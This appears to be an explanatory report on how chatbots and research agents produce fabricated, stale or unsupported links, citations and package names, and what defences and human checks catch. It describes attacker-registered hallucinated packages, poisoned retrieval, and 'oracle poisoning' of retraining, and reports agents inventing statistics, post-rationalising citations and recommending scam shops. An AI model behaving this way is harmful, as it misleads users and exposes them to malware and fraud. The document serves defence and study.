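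Hillah and colleagues tried this on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. Checking package records added ten flags, all for two young packages with no named author. The researchers don't claim that either package is malicious, and both may well be legitimate. The models hadn't invented the names, because the prompts had asked for those libraries by name. The detector gave each package about a 30% chance of being fake, a figure based on the researchers' judgement rather than data. A package's record can therefore raise reasonable doubts about it, but neither study shows that checking the record can detect an actual attack.

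### Preventing invented names altogether

Other defences change what the model writes. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) restrict a model to names on a list. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) retrain a model, using PyPI to check its answers. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a way to adjust only the parts of a model most involved in inventing names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven methods that need no retraining, three of which appear below.

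| Defence | Models | Invented names before | Invented names after | Effect on a registered fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting names to a list | Five with 7–8 billion parameters | 3.3–8.4% | 0% | Allows it if the list includes it |
| Retraining with PyPI as judge | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | Makes it more likely |
| Retraining with PyPI as judge | DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | Makes it more likely |
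| Editing parts of the model | Three open models | Not comparable | 65% lower on new prompts | Depends on how the training labels were made |
| Adding real package names to the prompt | Eight with 1–8 billion parameters | 29.7% | 18.1% | May suggest it |
| Always choosing the likeliest token | The same eight | 29.7% | 25.6% | None |
| Asking the model to check its answer | The same eight | 29.7% | 25.6% | None, unless the model notices |

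The prompts differed between studies, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. Editing also helped less outside the task it targeted. When the edited models wrote whole programs, they invented only 13% fewer names than before.

PackMonitor is the only method that reduces invented package names to zero. It monitors the model's output for a `pip install` command, then blocks any token that can't lead to a name on its list and lets the model end a name only if the name is complete. In the experiments, the list contained all 706,618 names on PyPI at the time, and the method slowed the models by 7–28%. It covers install commands in chat answers but not dependency files or the work of coding agents.

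A listed name can still be the wrong one. In an example from the paper, a model asked for Google's Protocol Buffers starts to write `google-protobuf`, which isn't on the list. The real package is `protobuf`. PackMonitor blocks the invented name, but the model may already have written `google-`, and it must then finish with some other listed package that starts that way. Liu and colleagues would count the result as valid. The invented name would have caused an error without PackMonitor, but now the command installs a package the programmer didn't want, possibly one that a stranger registered under a similar name.

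This weakness comes from the list, so a better list can fix much of it. Liu and colleagues note that an organisation can supply its own list, which could be limited to packages its staff have reviewed. An old copy of PyPI's list would keep out fakes registered after it was made, but also new legitimate packages.

The method that adds real package names to the prompt has a similar weakness. For each question, the software searches the registry for five packages with relevant descriptions. Adding their names cut the rate of invented names by 11 percentage points in Python, 23 in Ruby and 25 in Rust, but raised it by 13 in JavaScript. An attacker could give a fake package a description that matches a common task, and the software would then add that package to the prompt. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* acknowledges that such a search can be poisoned.

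More troubling, retraining can teach a model to recommend an attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues had a model answer 20 coding prompts and many rewordings of them, and checked each package it named against a copy of PyPI's index. They then trained the model to make names in the index more likely and missing names less likely. If an attacker has registered an invented name, the index includes it, so the training makes the model more likely to recommend it. The researchers call this "oracle poisoning" and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it.

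To see the effect, suppose a model's answers contain 100 invented names, one of them registered. Retraining cut the smaller model's rate by 88%. If the 99 unregistered names fell by that much, about 12 would remain, and the registered one would make up one in 13 of the inventions instead of one in 100. The total would look much better while the danger stayed the same, or grew if training made the registered name more common. (Spracklen and colleagues describe this as a limitation and didn't test it. They recommend training on a copy of the registry that someone has audited for fakes. Their test prompts were also rewordings of the original 20, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.)

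The usual scores for these defences don't show whether a package that exists is safe. Hillah and colleagues point out that a detector which only looks up names will score perfectly if the same lookup decides which answers are correct. In their own test, it scored 100% for both precision and recall. Likewise, PackMonitor's 0% means that every name was on the list, and a malicious package on the list would count as a success.

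### Real domains with the wrong owner

Web addresses have the same problem, because an invented domain passes a reachability check once a criminal has registered it. Unit 42 notes that a new domain has no history of abuse, so blocklists may miss it too.

An old domain can be more deceptive than a new one. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains to Redirect Traffic* (2026), the security company Infoblox found that people re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. The buyers include investors and security researchers who want to keep the domains away from criminals, so not every re-registration is part of an attack.

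Whoever buys an expired domain can inherit its visitors, its search ranking and email meant for the previous owner. Security software may also rate it as safer than a new domain because of its history. A model can send users to such a domain by correctly reproducing an address from its training text, if the domain has changed hands since the text was written.

A saved copy in the Wayback Machine doesn't show that the same people still run the site. An old registration date doesn't show this either, because some auctions sell an expiring domain before the registry releases it, and the domain may then keep its original date.

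Chatbots also recommend fake shops that are already online. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a study by the company Podqi, which asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands and what the brands' regional websites were. Perplexity's answers included risky sites 15% of the time, ChatGPT's 8% and Gemini's 4%. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers, some posed as shops that had closed, and others sold knockoffs.

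Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% warned against it. Results were worse for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. The study's questions invited a list of shops, so these rates don't apply to chatbot answers in general. But even a model that never invented an address could give all of these links, and they would pass an existence check.

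### What does add evidence

The best evidence is a link from a source that the reader already trusts. A programmer can start at a project's official website and follow its link to the package registry, and a bank's customer can use the address printed on the back of a card. Anyone can publish a package that links to a famous project on GitHub, which is why the GitHub feature in Raj and Sahu's classifier is weak, but a stranger can't normally make the project's own website link to that package. Official instructions sometimes contain a wrong package name, so this method can fail, but it ties the name to the right organisation, which an existence check can't do.

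An owner who has maintained well-known packages for years is also more reassuring than an account created last week with a single upload. But ownership can change. *CHASE* (2026), a paper about detecting malicious Python packages, notes that PyPI has a policy for transferring abandoned names to new owners, and that some harmless packages turn malicious in an update.

Age is useful mainly as a warning about new names. If a package appeared after a model's training data ended, the data can't have included it, so a recommendation from memory is probably an invention or a coincidence. An old package isn't necessarily safe. *CHASE* cites one that stole passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

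Some teams don't install any package or version until it has been public for a set period, such as two weeks. This gives security companies and other users time to find malware first. The delay works best against attacks on popular packages, where many people would notice a problem. Few people download a package with an invented name, so the delay helps only if an automated scanner catches the malware. A typical waiting period would not have stopped the package that went unnoticed for more than three years.

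Pinning protects a team from later changes to a package it has already chosen. The team records the package's exact version and a digital fingerprint of its files, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. A malicious update or a new owner then can't change what the team installs until someone deliberately changes the record. But if the package was already malicious when the team pinned it, the installer will keep installing the same malware.

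## Does answering from retrieved pages prevent false citations?

Answering from retrieved pages can prevent fabricated links, but only if software controls which addresses appear in the answer. It doesn't prevent false claims. In a 2026 test of research agents, at least 94% of the links from each leading model opened, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims.

### Three ways to attach a link

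Suppose a chatbot searches the web before it answers the question about street trees, and the search returns three pages:

1. `maps.citycouncil.example/trees/shade`
2. `heatlab.example/2014/pavement-survey`
3. `energyagency.example/cooling-bills`

In the simplest design, the model reads the retrieved pages and writes the whole answer, including the addresses. It can still make up an address from memory, such as `healthministry.example/guidance/school-shade-2023`.

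In a second design, the model never writes an address:

1. The software numbers the retrieved pages and keeps a list of which address belongs to which number.
2. The model writes a claim and puts a number after it, such as [3].
3. The software looks up the number and inserts the stored address.

The ministry's guidance has no number, so the model can't link to it. If the model writes [9] when there are only three pages, the lookup fails and no link appears.

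In a third design, the model writes addresses, but before the user sees the answer, software compares each one with the list of fetched pages and deletes any that aren't on it, so the ministry link disappears. Yelp's chatbot uses a check like this. The comparison must ignore harmless differences, such as a slash at the end, or it will delete good links too.

The second and third designs rule out fabricated links, as long as the list contains only real pages. That condition may not hold if an agent opens addresses it has written itself. Zhang found that about one site in eight returned a success code for a random path, so an invented address on such a site could end up on the list of fetched pages. Software can avoid this by listing only addresses that came from a search.

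Neither design prevents stale links. If the search index still lists the pavement survey after the laboratory has deleted it, source 2 leads to an error page. Opening every page before answering would catch this, but a page can still disappear afterwards.

Neither design checks the claim against the cited page. The model can write that trees cut cooling bills by a fifth and cite [3], and the software will insert a working link to a page about insulation.

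In a system with several steps, a citation number can also fail to lead to a web page. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* that one open-source research agent's reports sometimes cited the agent's own intermediate notes.

### What the providers' documentation describes

OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, describes a version of the second design. The model cites a retrieved item by a reference such as `turn0file0`, and the sample instructions rule out citing items that lack one. OpenAI says that with its web search tool, the reply also includes a separate list of cited pages, with each page's address, title, and the part of the answer that used it.

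According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. These don't count as tokens the model has read or written, which suggests software fills them in. A reader can also compare the quoted text with the claim.

How citations appear can depend on the product and its settings. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, web search comes without citations. Anthropic's *Search results* warns that an answer may contain few or no citations if the prompt asks only for JSON, a data format for programs. With xAI's models, a developer can turn off the links in the text, which leaves only a list of the sources the search came across, some of which the answer may not have used.

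A developer who asks the model to write its own list of links is using the first design again. Rao and colleagues asked for such a list on ExpertQA, but they based their published rates on the search tools' records instead.

This documentation is for developers, and the companies' own apps may work differently. A model can also write a URL in its answer alongside the links that software attaches, as ChatGPT probably did in Nieman Lab's 2024 test.

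### SourceCheckup and the links that search didn't fix

SourceCheckup is an automatic test of medical answers that Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), by four of the researchers, describes an earlier version. It works as follows:

1. Generate medical questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
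2. Collect each model's answer and its sources.
3. Test whether each address leads to a valid page.
4. Split the answer into statements and have GPT-4 check each one against the sources.

The researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions and collected more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Rao and colleagues report that 40–70% of the addresses from models without web access were valid. Stanford HAI says that invalid addresses were not a problem with a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first.

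Answering from retrieved pages did not eliminate unsupported statements. Up to 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with search had no support in any source it gave, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For questions based on Reddit, its sources fully supported only 30% of the answers. It once recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but the source discussed only biphasic ones, which use less current.

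The scoring behind these rates was fairly lenient, because a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one cited for something else.

Search can nearly eliminate invented links in one product but leave many in another. SourceCheckup found almost no invalid links from a model with search, while Rao and colleagues later classed 3–13% of the links from search-equipped systems as fabricated. Both results can be right, because SourceCheckup tested only one such model, in one field, and that model searched before summarising what it found. Rao and colleagues tested ten systems, some of which may have let the model write addresses from memory. Their rates also count real pages that nobody had archived as fabricated.

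### Real papers with the wrong number

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026) reported on a newer medical test, described in a medRxiv preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues. They had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search turned on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

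Only 0.6% of the faulty references, or fewer than one in 500 of all references, were pure fabrications. In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed number belonged to a different article.

A model could describe the right paper, cite it for the right claim, and still get its PubMed number wrong. The reported results therefore don't show how often the cited papers supported the claims, although Yesil Science presents the errors as real papers "cited for claims they never actually made". The results do suggest that the models wrote the PubMed numbers themselves, because software that copied each number from the search result would have prevented most of these errors.

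Shin and colleagues also tested an automatic checker on 270 references that experts had reviewed. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound ones. That is a very good result for checking references, but the checker would still have to read the papers to find out whether they support the claims they are cited for.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

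The best-known early figure comes from a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, although people rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average. All four products have changed since then, but newer systems also leave many claims unsupported.

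*Cited but Not Verified* provides the broadest recent comparison. Its 14 models searched the web and wrote reports on questions from two sets of research tasks, then software fetched the cited pages and a language model judged them. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Links that opened | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
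| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of these seven, and nearly all of them led to a working page on the right subject, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims. The newer models aren't consistently better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored well below their predecessors.

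The true support rates are probably somewhat higher than these. A claim failed if the judge was uncertain. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. Each page also had to support the claim alone, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both.

More searching reduced the share of claims that the cited pages supported. With a limit of 2 tool calls (mostly searches and page visits), the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%. *Cited but Not Verified* attributes the decline to information overload. That is plausible, but the rates for short searches seem to rest on few claims. For example, Claude's rates at 10 calls, 92.3% for working links and 74.4% for support, would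 fit 36 and 29 out of 39. Longer reports may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

Hirsch and colleagues used a stricter measure called *citation recall*. Among sentences that need a citation, it is the share whose cited pages support them, so a missing citation counts as a failure. They tested three leading open-source research agents and discarded any address not in the agent's record of retrieved pages, as in the third design. The agents scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%.

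They also traced each failure to the step where it began. In the best agent, Nvidia's AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in the final reports were claims that the material given to that step didn't support. Most of the rest were citation mistakes, such as a correct statement with some or all of its links missing. In the worst agent, TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims. It often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it.

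The agents made few mistakes when they summarised one page at a time and many more when they combined several. In AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts copied from a single page were faulty, while 62% of the sampled sentences in summaries of all the pages from a search had errors. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the final writing step the original extracts instead of notes from another step, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. The standard errors are about four points, so the gain could be chance.

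An agent can also fail by hardly citing anything. *DREAM* (2026) gives two open-source agents citation scores of 4.8 and 1.0 because they rarely tied a claim to a source. One of them, Tongyi Deep Research, still came second of three for factual accuracy, with a score of 55. A low citation score therefore doesn't mean the claims are false, but without sources readers can't check them.

*DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity, grades citation quality mainly by whether a report cites the right primary documents. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, of which about five concern citations, and the score is the weighted share of those criteria that the report met. Perplexity's own agent scored highest, at 64.6%. That figure is not the share of claims supported by their sources, and a report could score well by citing the expected documents even if it misquoted them.

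The figures in this table therefore measure different things:

| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Sentences that their own citations fully support | 51.5% |
| Stanford HAI, GPT-4 with search | Statements that any source in the answer supports | About 70% |
| *Cited but Not Verified*, 11 leading models | Claims that the cited page supports | 39–77% |
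| Hirsch and colleagues, three agents | Sentences needing a citation that have one and are supported | 7–59% |
| *DRACO*, seven systems | Weighted criteria for citing suitable sources | 42–65% |

### Citing after the fact

The model in the street-tree example may have remembered its claim about cooling bills from its training text and then picked a retrieved page that seemed to match because it mentioned such bills. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

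They tested for it with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them:

1. The model answered a question from five short Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a phrase with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. They asked the question again with the altered passage among the sources.
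4. They counted how often the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

A model that reads its sources properly shouldn't cite a passage for a bare phrase at its end, because the phrase isn't evidence for anything. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the researchers had chosen the passage at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the cases in which the new answer repeated the original phrase.

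The abstract's figure of "up to 57% of the citations" lacking faithfulness comes from altered passages of the kind most likely to fool the model. It isn't an estimate of how often models cite after the fact in normal use, although others have repeated it as if it described ordinary answers.

The experiment gives good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the model answered from memory, because the passage it originally cited could still be among the sources. The model may have read the answer there and cited the altered passage as well. Wallat and colleagues call their test preliminary and say that confirming its assumptions would require looking inside the model. They tested only one model, in a compressed form.

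A citation added after the fact can still be correct. Suppose a model remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then attaches a retrieved page that says so. The page supports the claim whether or not the model relied on it. Some systems deliberately write the answer first and then search for sources. According to Rao and colleagues, human judges in a study by Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar error rates for the two methods, 41% for citing while writing and 37% for adding citations afterwards.

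A model may cite the retrieved page that agrees with the answer it would have given without retrieval, and leave out the others. If its training data is out of date, it could cite an old page that supports the claim and omit a newer one that contradicts it. Checking the cited page wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Can software check support?

Most of these support rates come from automatic checkers, which work in roughly the same way:

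1. Split the answer into sentences and find the ones that need a citation.
2. Decide which citations belong to each sentence.
3. Get the text of the cited pages.
4. Ask a language model whether the text supports the sentence.

Given the energy agency's page and the claim about trees and cooling bills, the model should answer no.

Hirsch and colleagues compared their checker with human judges on 50 sentences, using six possible verdicts. The checker matched the humans' verdict on 76% of them, but with so few sentences the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people scored 0.71 with each other, and the checker scored 0.62 against their final verdicts.

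In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another, according to Stanford HAI. This is encouraging, but a consensus is easier to match than one doctor's opinion because it reduces the effect of individual mistakes. *Cited but Not Verified* says that people reviewed 50–100 of its judge's decisions to calibrate it, but doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge.

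Even a fairly accurate checker can distort a support rate. Suppose it gets 15% of supported claims and 15% of unsupported claims wrong, and the pages really support 90 of 100 claims:

> claims passed = 90 × 0.85 + 10 × 0.15 = 78

The checker reports that the pages support 78% of the claims when they support 90%, and 13 or 14 of the 22 claims it flags as unsupported are supported. If the pages supported only half of the claims, the supported claims it wrongly flags and the unsupported claims it misses would cancel out, and the reported rate would be correct. Checkers like this one therefore make good systems look worse than they are.

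The choice of judge can affect a score more than the choice of system. In *DRACO*, three models graded the same reports from Perplexity's agent and gave overall scores of 50.4%, 70.5% and 75.5%. The four best systems ranked in almost the same order under each judge, so such scores are better for comparing systems than for estimating how often each one is right.

A checker can judge only the text it receives, and in Zhang's tests that text was often a block notice or an empty frame instead of the page. A checker may also truncate long pages. The checker in *Cited but Not Verified* used only the first 5,000 characters to judge whether a page was on topic, and the paper doesn't say whether it used more to judge whether the page supported the claim. Hirsch and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the text the agent had retrieved, but they left out tables, which may contain many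 of a report's numbers.

Even a perfect checker would pass a false claim if the cited page contained the same error, because it only compares the answer with the page. An outdated guideline, a retracted study or a scammer's website can support a false claim word for word.

The page may also be accurate but wrong for the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for that purpose. For health information, adequacy depends on things like the date of a study and the people it covered. A page about adult doses could fully support an answer about a drug, but the answer could still be dangerous if a parent is asking about a child.

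## How should a person check the links in an answer?

Anyone who plans to repeat a claim should find the passage in the cited source that supports it. Before logging in, paying or installing something, a person should ignore the link and start from the organisation's own website or documentation. Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes, but researchers who recorded what people did found that few looked at the sources.

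### Do people check?

Surveys differ widely on how often people check what AI tools tell them. In the *GhostCite* survey by Xu and colleagues, 65 of 75 researchers who use AI (87%) said they always look up a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use a chatbot at least monthly. Only 14 of them said they always verify its answers, and 39 said they never do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do.

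Researchers have more reason than most people to check a reference, but the 87% figure is probably still too high. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence, because 39 of 94 (41.5%) admitted pasting a reference record from the internet without checking it. The two answers don't strictly conflict, since the second question covered records from any source and two thirds of those who admitted it said they did it rarely.

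Reviewers don't make up for careless authors. Of the 30 respondents who review papers, 18 skim the reference list and 5 don't look at it (77% combined). Only two said they frequently click a DOI link to check that a paper exists.

Records of behaviour show even less checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. The sample is tiny, though these students had at least been told to look for errors.

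People reading a quick summary click links far less often. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, people in Pew's browsing data from March 2025 clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of cases. Pew Research Center reports that 88% of those summaries cited at least three sources. Some readers may have checked in other ways, and many probably had no need to.

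### Citations raise trust even when they are wrong

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one, or five. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one averaged 8.10, and those with five averaged 8.17. The gain is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. It is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten.

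Trust was 0.27 points lower among participants who got random citations, which had nothing to do with the answer, than among those who got relevant ones. The answers displayed only numbers such as [1], and the address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over the number, which people did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. For the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same, so most of the gap probably came from differences between the two groups of people rather than from people noticing bad citations.

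In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as inflation and gun control. Adding references made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or invented. The increase in trust was significant on only three of the nine topics. The references also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer, so they did encourage some scrutiny.

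Users' choices between competing answers fit this pattern. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that people preferred answers with more citations, and that even irrelevant citations went along with higher preference. (Answers with many citations may also be better in other ways.)

A credible-looking source may discourage checking. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, asked 1,417 people in Germany which answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither cited sources nor a reminder to verify made people significantly more likely to do so, and highly credible sources made them less likely. People mostly chose to verify what they already doubted. A fabricated link to a health ministry could therefore be checked less often than a real link to an unknown blog.

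### Does a "verified" label change how carefully people read?

No one seems to have run an experiment that randomly adds a "verified" label to AI citations and measures how carefully people then read. The closest evidence comes from a university economics course where a tutor checked AI-generated study materials and released them under the label "AI-generated and academically verified" (Dang and Nguyen, 2026, *Verified, not generated*). Dang and Nguyen collected comments from 36 students. One said the label let them relax and stop waiting for mistakes, while another said it made them more critical.

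Every student with access to the materials saw the label, so there was no comparison group. Dang and Nguyen leave a randomised test to future work. Several students said they trusted the label because they knew the tutor, so a tick from software may not have the same effect.

Research on confidence labels offers some indirect evidence. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a gardening, physics or medical question and asked how accurate it seemed on a scale of 1 to 5. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. This difference was small, and almost exactly the same as the difference between ratings of correct and incorrect answers.

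In a separate interview, one user took "high confidence" to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". That is one person's reading, but people could easily make the same mistake with a green tick.

### An order of checks

Each check in this table answers a narrower question than people may expect:

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
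|---|---|---|
| For a login, payment or installation, reach the organisation's site without using the link | The reader is dealing with the right organisation | Whether the rest of the answer is true |
| Open the link | Something is at the address | Whether it is the right page |
| Compare the title, author and date | This is the source that the answer names | Whether it says what the answer says |
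| Find the relevant passage | The source discusses the point | Whether it agrees with the answer |
| Compare the passage with the claim | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right and up to date |

The first check comes before any click. The address or install command has to come from somewhere that doesn't depend on the model, such as a bank card or a project's own documentation. A second chatbot or a quick web search is less reliable, since both can turn up a phishing page. (If a package's documentation is unclear, its owner and age give some further evidence.)

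If a link is dead, the next step is to search for the exact title and look up the address in the Wayback Machine. Xu and colleagues asked the 75 AI users what they do when an AI tool gives a reference with a broken link or DOI:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Assume the work exists and look for it | 60% |
| Assume it is a hallucination and discard it | 32% |
| Ask the AI for another link | 5% |
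| Keep the reference and delete the DOI | 3% |

A person who finds a wrong DOI should search for the work itself and drop the reference if the search fails. Models often attach a wrong DOI to a real paper, so discarding the reference at once throws away real sources. Asking the model for another link may produce another fabricated one. Deleting the DOI but keeping the reference is the worst choice, because it removes the evidence that the reference may be fabricated.

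A search result doesn't always prove that a work exists, since some Google Scholar entries come only from other papers' reference lists. The person checking needs to find the work itself or the publisher's record of it. If neither turns up, "not found" is a safer description than "fabricated", especially for an old or obscure report.

Once the right page is open, the browser's search function is the quickest way to find a number or an unusual term. Comparing the page with the answer takes some care, because a summary can exaggerate a real finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or a result about one group into a result about everyone. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, cites a comparison of 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals.

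Illingworth suggests asking the model to quote the exact sentence that supports each claim. This saves time because the reader can search the page for those words. But a model can fabricate a quotation as easily as a reference, so the quotation is evidence only if the reader finds it in the source.

### One answer with five links

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how to run a poetry workshop about climate change. The answer below is an example with made-up addresses. The paper in its first sentence is real, though, and Claude once gave the same false description of it.

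> Poetry boosts memory by 27%, according to Illingworth and Jack's 2019 paper "Rhyme and reason" (`journal.example/rhyme-and-reason`). The city library recommends groups of no more than twelve (`citylibrary.example/2016/poetry-groups`). The arts council reported in 2022 that most schools now hold such workshops (`artscouncil.example/reports/climate-poetry-2022`). You can sign in to apply for a grant at `artscouncil-grants.example`. To print the poems as a booklet, you can install the free program Foldwell (`packages.example/foldwell-pdf`).

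The link to the paper opens, and the title and authors match. The year is wrong (the paper came out in 2018), but that is a common mistake in references to real work. The teacher discovers the problem only by looking for the 27% figure, which isn't in the paper. Illingworth, who wrote the paper with Kirsten Jack, explains that it is a qualitative study of poems from workshops with two community groups and didn't look at memory. Claude produced the false finding in April 2026, when Illingworth asked for a summary. Illingworth recognised the mistake only from having co-written the paper, and says nobody else could have detected it from the summary alone.

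The link to the library guide returns a 404, and a search for the guide's title finds nothing. The Wayback Machine has a copy from 2017, which does recommend groups of up to twelve. The link once worked, and the claim is sound, at least as a report of what the library advised then. The teacher can cite the saved copy and give its date.

The link to the arts council report also returns a 404, but there is no saved copy, and the report isn't in the council's own list of publications. A search for its title finds nothing. The report is probably fabricated, and the teacher should leave out the claim about schools unless another source supports it.

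To reach the grant login, the teacher uses the main website address printed on a letter from the council and follows the site's link to the grants page, without opening the chatbot's link. The teacher then doesn't need to work out whether the chatbot's address was genuine.

The package's registry page opens, so `foldwell-pdf` exists. But Foldwell's own documentation lists `foldwell` as the package to install. `foldwell-pdf` could be a harmless add-on or malware, and the teacher has no reason to install it to find out.

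A check of whether each link opens would have passed the paper and the package but failed the library guide, the only one of the five that supported a claim in the answer.

### How much checking is enough?

Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes two minutes, and reading around it takes perhaps ten. At two minutes each, ten links would take 20 minutes, which is too long for an answer read out of curiosity. Checking the one claim that is surprising or might change a decision is a reasonable compromise.

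In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a quarter of participants said that how much they checked depended on how serious a mistake might be. The study also found that people who didn't check mostly seemed to lack knowledge of the subject. Such people are the least likely to notice an error unaided, so an unfamiliar subject is a reason to check more.

Somebody should check every reference in a publication. Checking 50 references would take about an hour and 40 minutes at Illingworth's rate, though a reference that nobody can find takes much longer. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to examine 2,530 references their software had flagged. They advise authors to look up every title in a trusted index and to read at least the abstract of anything they cite. An abstract is often too short to support a specific claim, so the author may need to read the full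 text.

Publishers' rules on AI don't necessarily cover reference checking. For example, Xu and colleagues note that the engineering publisher IEEE requires authors to disclose their use of AI. Readers learn from the disclosure that an author used a model, but not whether anyone checked the references.

Courts hold lawyers to a stricter standard. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California appeals court warned that the lawyer responsible for a filing should personally read and verify every citation in it, whether or not the citation came from AI. That rule covers false quotations as well as invented cases. A lawyer also has to check that no later decision has overturned the case.

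When a link involves passwords, payments or code, a person has to check it before acting on it, because the harm can be immediate. A listing in a package registry isn't an endorsement. PyPI's project pages separate "verified details" from "unverified details", but a verified link means only that PyPI has confirmed a connection between the project and the linked site, not that the code is safe.

### What should a product show instead of a tick?

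A tick beside a link could mean that the page opened, that the title matched, or that somebody read the source and agreed with the answer. A better label would give the check, its date and what it didn't cover:

| What the product did | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Opened the address | "This page opened on 5 December 2026. We didn't check what it says." |
| Matched the title and authors | "The title and authors match the publisher's record (5 December 2026). We didn't check the claim." |
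| Had a model compare the claim with the page | "Our software thinks this passage supports the claim. No person has checked it." The passage follows. |
| Found a 404 and no saved copy | "We couldn't find this page on 5 December 2026. It may have moved, or it may never have existed." |
| Found a package name in a registry | "PyPI listed this name on 5 December 2026. We didn't check the owner or the code." |

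Nobody has tested this wording, and it may not have much effect, since reminders to verify had little effect in the German experiment. But the labels would at least be accurate. Dang and Nguyen recommend a similar record of who checked what, and when. They warn that people can keep trusting a label after the checking behind it has become careless.

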